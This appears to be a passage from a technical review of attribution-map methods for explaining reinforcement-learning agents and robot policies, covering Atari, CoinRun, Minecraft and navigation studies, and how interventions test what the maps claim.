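| Perturbation | Blurs a small region and measures the change in output | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | Masks a whole object and measures the change in output | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | Displays the weights of an attention mechanism inside the agent | 9 | 8 | 0 |

None of the 21 claims based on gradient maps came with an experiment, but three other claims did. One of these was about a Pac-Man agent that seemed to have memorised positions in the maze. The experimenters added a food pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it.

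Some claims were too vague to test. One paper interpreted an attribution map from Seaquest, a submarine game, as showing that the agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues doubt that any observation could refute a claim about "misunderstanding". A testable version would predict that the agent fires as often at a diver as at an enemy in the same position. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every claim in a fixed form: certain objects have high attribution, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. An experimenter can then change the objects and test whether the agent behaves as the claimed representation predicts.

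### Moving the bricks, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this form with ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets experimenters set the position of every object. They trained one agent to play Breakout and another to play Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. For each altered scene they computed a gradient map, a perturbation map and an object map.

The Breakout claim was that the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel through the bricks and aims the ball at it. Maps of Breakout often highlight the tunnel, but when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks or slid them sideways, the highlighting depended heavily on where the tunnel was. It became weaker as the tunnel moved left and stronger as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

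The maps may still have been accurate despite this result. A network with fixed weights can respond to a tunnel in one place and ignore it in another, and an accurate map should then change when the tunnel moves. The comparison also covers only the maps, so it doesn't show whether the agent sent the ball towards the moved tunnel.

In Amidar, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the agent's character. This suggested that the agent used the score to follow a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues reset the display to 0 every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Over 50 runs, the agent's reward fell by varying amounts, typically because it died early, but the attribution on the score stayed close to its usual pattern.

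They rightly conclude that the maps don't determine the behaviour. But the loss of reward also supports the simplest reading of the maps, that the score affects this agent's actions. The maps couldn't show how a particular score would change those actions. Suppose the logit of "left" minus that of "right" is s − 100, where s is the score. The gradient is 1 at both s = 50 and s = 150, but the agent goes right at 50 and left at 150.

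Atrey and colleagues also correlated the change in reward with the change in attribution at each time step. The correlations were small, between −0.10 and 0.29 across the three map types. They call the object-map correlations insignificant in all but one case, but they report p-values below 0.001 for three of the four interventions. It is safer to ignore the p-values because they match a calculation that treats 1,000 successive time steps as independent.

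The third claim was that the agent detects nearby enemies in order to avoid them, because enemies close to the agent seemed to light up. Atrey and colleagues compared attribution with distance for five enemies over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved the enemies nearer or farther and compared again. If closeness raises attribution, the correlations should be clearly negative:

| Map type | Ordinary play | After moving the enemies |
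|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 for all five |
| Perturbation | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Object | −0.298 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |

The perturbation maps did give somewhat more attribution to nearby enemies in ordinary play, so the visual impression had some basis. But the pattern mostly disappeared when the experimenters set the distance themselves, which suggests that something other than distance produced it. The value of −0.298 for object maps is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would fit its p-value of 0.35. The exact zeros for gradient maps also look odd, and may mean that the gradient on the moved enemies was zero throughout or that the calculation failed.

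### Exploration and explanation

Atrey and colleagues conclude that attribution maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't support an explanation without other evidence. Their review makes a strong case for this, since 43 of the 46 claims they examined rested on maps without a further experiment, and their own experiments cast doubt on all three claims they tested.

The experiments provide less evidence about whether the maps are faithful to the network. They tested human explanations involving tunnels, routes and avoidance, and a map can be accurate about pixels even when the explanation is wrong. They also covered only two games and one training algorithm, and did not include IG. Moving objects in the game avoids crude pixel edits, but the resulting scene may still be unfamiliar to the agent. For example, a wall of bricks shifted sideways may never occur in play.

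### Attribution and editing in CoinRun

In 2020, another group of researchers tested their interpretation of an agent's attributions by editing the agent's network. The agent played CoinRun, a platform game in which it must dodge enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the right end of a randomly generated level. It had no memory and received a single 64-by-64-pixel image. The network's value output estimated the probability of reaching the coin, discounted for the time it would take, and its policy output gave a probability for each of nine actions.

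The researchers attributed the value to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. They chose the third of five convolutional layers because its units seemed to detect objects. With all activations at zero as the baseline, the attribution of an activation aᵢ was

aᵢ × average of ∂V/∂aᵢ at the points 0.1a, 0.2a, …, a

where a is the list of all the layer's activations and V is the value. Ten steps are fewer than integrated gradients usually needs. A positive attribution is good news for the agent's chances, compared with the zero baseline, and a negative one is bad news.

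This layer has 32 channels at every position, which is too many to read. The researchers collected attributions from a few thousand frames and simplified them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of non-negative numbers by mixing a few fixed patterns in varying amounts. To handle negative attributions, they put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. Most patterns consisted almost entirely of one channel. The researchers used the image patches that activated each pattern most to identify the patterns as buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and so on.

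These features helped explain some of the network's errors. In one frame, the value rose from 95% to 98% because a yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the crouching agent looked like a buzzsaw.

Some attributions had unexpected signs. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. The researchers' best guess was that correlated features caused this. Suppose a coin and a long wall always appear together at the end of a level, and the value should rise by 2 percentage points when they do. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both solutions work equally well in ordinary levels, but the second gives the wall a negative attribution even though the wall appears just before success.

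Unusual frames were even harder to interpret. In the frame with the imaginary buzzsaw, most features had substantial positive and negative attributions, and much of the attribution fell outside the chosen patterns. The factorisation gives every frame equal weight, so a few outliers hardly affect the patterns. It may therefore describe the network worst in the frames where the network makes a mistake.

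### What the edit confirmed and what it missed

To blind the agent to a feature, the researchers removed that feature's direction from the input to the next layer. If v is the direction, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix. With two channels and v = (1, 0), this turns an activation of (5, 3) into (0, 3). They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded the percentage that it failed, by cause:

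| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The first edit confirms that the agent uses the buzzsaw feature to avoid buzzsaws, because buzzsaw failures rose about 34-fold and other failures didn't. The second edit was slightly less specific, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

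But the first edit did not make the agent fully blind to buzzsaws. With the original network and invisible buzzsaws, the agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit caused only about 39% as many additional failures as making the buzzsaws invisible did. Repeating the procedure could raise this to at most about 50% without damaging the agent's other abilities. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the attribution features missed.

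The edit also removes a feature from every frame, so it doesn't test whether the attribution of a particular buzzsaw had the right size or sign. Nor does it show that IG was necessary, since factorising the activations also produced a buzzsaw feature.

Such features were much harder to find in agents trained on few levels. Two agents trained on only 100 levels completed over 99.9% of those levels but only 62% and 64% of new ones. To estimate value, one such agent used features that focused on irrelevant background objects, apparently because it had memorised how much of each level was left. Attributions that look like nonsense may therefore accurately describe an agent that has memorised its training levels.

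### The coin that moved

In the original game, the coin is always at the far right, so going for the coin and going to the end of the level lead to the same behavior. Another group trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran to the end of the level and picked up the coin only when it was in their way. The agent from the attribution study did the same.

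This seems to conflict with the attributions, which had shown the coin as good news. One explanation is that they explained the value output, whereas the agent chooses its actions from the policy output. Suppose the value is

0.90 + 0.05 × coin + 0.03 × wall

where each feature is 1 if it is in view and 0 if not, and the logit of "right" always exceeds the others by 4. From a baseline with neither feature in view, IG gives the coin 0.05 for the value and 0 for the policy. Both attributions are correct. The coin tells this network that it is about to succeed, but has no effect on where it goes.

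The two outputs probably didn't differ this clearly in the real agents. When the group that relocated the coins repeated the attribution analysis, the coin generally no longer had a positive attribution for the value either. In one complete run, the value changed much more in response to the approaching right-hand wall than to the coin. The group concluded that both outputs had come to favour the end of the level.

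One of the researchers behind the original attribution study agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end, but raised several questions about the new attributions:

- The relocated-coin levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the squares that display the agent's speed, so they differed from the training levels in more than the coin's position.
- The new analysis chose its features using the altered levels. The old coin feature might still have had some attribution but not enough for the factorisation to select it.
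- A lower attribution could mean that the early layers no longer detected the coin as well, or that the later layers gave the detection less weight.

One could check the last two points by keeping the original coin feature and measuring its activation and attribution in the altered levels.

Someone who wants to know why the agent moves right would do better to start by explaining the policy output. But that wouldn't settle the question in ordinary levels, where an agent that chases coins and one that runs right take the same actions. Even if an attribution to the coin were correct there, we couldn't use it to predict what the agent would do if the coin were elsewhere. We can find that out by moving the coin, without any attribution.

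### A villager under the leaves

Changing the scene also exposed a mistake by VPT, a 250-million-parameter agent that plays Minecraft. VPT learned from 70,000 hours of human play and then practised making a diamond pickaxe, which starts with chopping wood. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested whether it recognised trees by misleading cues, as image classifiers often do. They put a villager in brown clothes under leaves and logs, where a tree's trunk would be, and fenced him in with invisible blocks. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

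The maps had not indicated this. Jucys and colleagues first examined attention weights, which show how much each part of the network draws on each of the last 128 frames. Most attention went to the latest three or four frames and a few earlier ones. This gave clues about how VPT keeps track of a long task with about six seconds of memory, but not about what it treats as a tree.

They also computed plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps, which passed the weight-scrambling and label-scrambling tests. When VPT saw a tree from a distance, these maps highlighted the leaves more than the trunk, which fits the mistake. But when a real tree and the villager were both in view, the maps highlighted the tree slightly more. Someone who saw only these maps might have concluded that the agent could tell the two apart.

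The experiment shows that the scene can trigger an attack, but not which parts of the scene matter. The leaves, the brown clothes, the lack of movement and the logs overhead could each contribute. Changing them one at a time would test the effect of each.

That would take many runs, because VPT samples its actions from the probabilities it computes. When Jucys and colleagues gave it enough wood to start crafting, it threw the wood away and went looking for trees. They then needed over 500 episodes to see this happen again. A single striking episode is therefore weak evidence of what an intervention does.

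### Attributions for robot and navigation policies

Recent robot policies take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Oliveira Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, compared attribution methods on four such models that navigate buildings. They used IG to explain the average log-probability of the model's output tokens. For the interventional significance score (ISS), they blurred parts of the image and measured how far the planned path changed. To evaluate the methods, they marked by hand the parts of the image that mattered for the next move at 200 decision points, then measured what fraction of each attribution map's highest-ranked pixels fell inside the marked regions.

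| Model | ISS, top 1% | IG, top 1% | ISS, top 50% | IG, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

ISS matched the human markings better among the top 1% of pixels, though barely so for NaVILA, and the advantage was gone by the top 50%. Oliveira Makowski and colleagues suggest that gradients fade as they propagate back through such large models. The different targets could also contribute, since the gradient of a log-probability shrinks when the model is confident.

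A map can agree with people without being faithful to the model, and these scores also need to be compared with chance. A random map would score the share of the image that is marked. That share must be at least about 20% here, because 40% of the pixels in the top-ranked half of one model's map fell inside the marked regions.

Masking an object and looking inside the network gives another measure. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, replaced the target object with the image's average colour and computed

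‖h_masked − h_original‖ / ‖h_original‖

for each layer of a robot policy called π0.5, where h is the layer's representation of the action. The ratio rose through the early and middle layers and fell in the late ones. They interpret the fall as a loss of visual information. But the ratio would also fall if the difference stayed at 2 while the size of h grew from 10 to 20, so it doesn't establish that information was lost.

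Altering the late layers to carry forward more of the earlier updates raised the ratio. On a benchmark with five kinds of variation, π0.5's average success rate rose from 48.2% to 50.1%. The whole gain came from one kind, where success rose from 6.8% to 18.8%, while success on three of the others fell slightly. A stronger response to the object therefore doesn't reliably mean better behaviour.

### Effects that arrive through later observations

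All of these measures look at one step. Over a whole run, an input can also matter because it changes what the agent sees later. Suppose an agent receives a single number o₀, takes the action a₀ = π(o₀), and the environment returns the next observation, o₁ = E(o₀, a₀). By the chain rule, the effect of o₀ on the next action is

da₁/do₀ = π′(o₁) × [∂E/∂o₀ + ∂E/∂a₀ × π′(o₀)]

A gradient map at either step contains only π′ at that step, and not the derivatives of E, which describe the environment.

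The missing terms can make the same immediate effect disappear or grow. If blurring one image makes a robot veer by 1 cm, the robot is off by only 0.03 cm after five more steps when each step halves the error, but by 7.6 cm when each step increases it by half.

The navigation models provide a real example. Oliveira Makowski and colleagues blurred part of each model's stored images and measured the immediate change in its plan, keeping the model on the correct route. They then let the models navigate with blurred memories and recorded how often they succeeded:

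| Model | No blurring | 50% blurred | 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 55.97% | 50.00% | 35.82% |
| DualVLN | 48.51% | 44.03% | 21.64% |
| AwareVLN | 58.21% | 49.25% | 15.67% |
| NaVILA | 50.00% | 48.51% | 14.18% |

AwareVLN's plans were less sensitive to the blurring than NaVILA's, but its success rate fell more, by 43 percentage points against 36. CorrectNav's plans changed considerably, yet its performance held up best. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 134 episodes, which would give each a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference between AwareVLN and NaVILA could be due to chance. CorrectNav's advantage at 90% is clearer. CorrectNav may recover from altered decisions by using the current image and the instruction.

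Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, build the whole run into the attribution. They studied OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy that plans eight actions at a time, on 30 simulated tasks. Their method has four steps:

1. Record one successful run and divide it into phases where the robot's movements change. Most tasks had four or five.
2. Treat each input in each phase as a separate block. The inputs are an external camera, a camera on the wrist, the robot's own position readings and the instruction.
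3. Replace selected blocks with an average image, average readings or an empty instruction, and run the task again from the same start. The robot receives new observations that reflect its altered movements.
4. Estimate each block's Shapley value, with success or failure at the end of the run as the score.

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between phases, which an average over the whole run would not show.

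To test the rankings, they replaced the top one to five blocks and measured the loss of success (deletion), or kept only those blocks and measured the recovery (insertion). Higher is better for both:

| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Effect on success of replacing one block | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

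IMPACT-VLA clearly beat the ranking by immediate change in action on both tests. It had some advantage, since the tests used the same replacements and measure of success as its attributions. The immediate ranking also came from perturbing inputs, so these results don't measure how well gradients or IG would do. However, gradients share that ranking's limitation, because they too measure only an input's effect on the action, not on what happens afterward.

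Kim and Park also found that later inputs can make up for earlier ones. Among pairs of blocks with a negative interaction, the later block raised the success rate by 0.025 when the earlier one was intact and by 0.082 when it wasn't. Choosing pairs with a negative interaction guarantees the direction of this difference, because a negative interaction means that the later block helps more when the earlier one is missing. But when they tested 38 of the strongest pairs on new combinations of blocks, the average interaction was still negative, at −0.066.

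The robot didn't always return to its original path when it recovered. In this smaller group of pairs, replacing the earlier block made the robot's hand drift from the reference path, with the average distance growing from 2.4 cm to 10.5 cm. Yet in many cases the later input still helped it complete the task by a different route. The replacement would therefore have a large effect if measured by movement, but might have almost none if measured by task success.

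Rerunning the task takes a lot of compute. Five phases and four inputs give 20 blocks, and 128 random orders require 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs per task for each type of replacement. A gradient map needs one backward pass per step, so it can still be useful for choosing a few inputs to test in complete runs.
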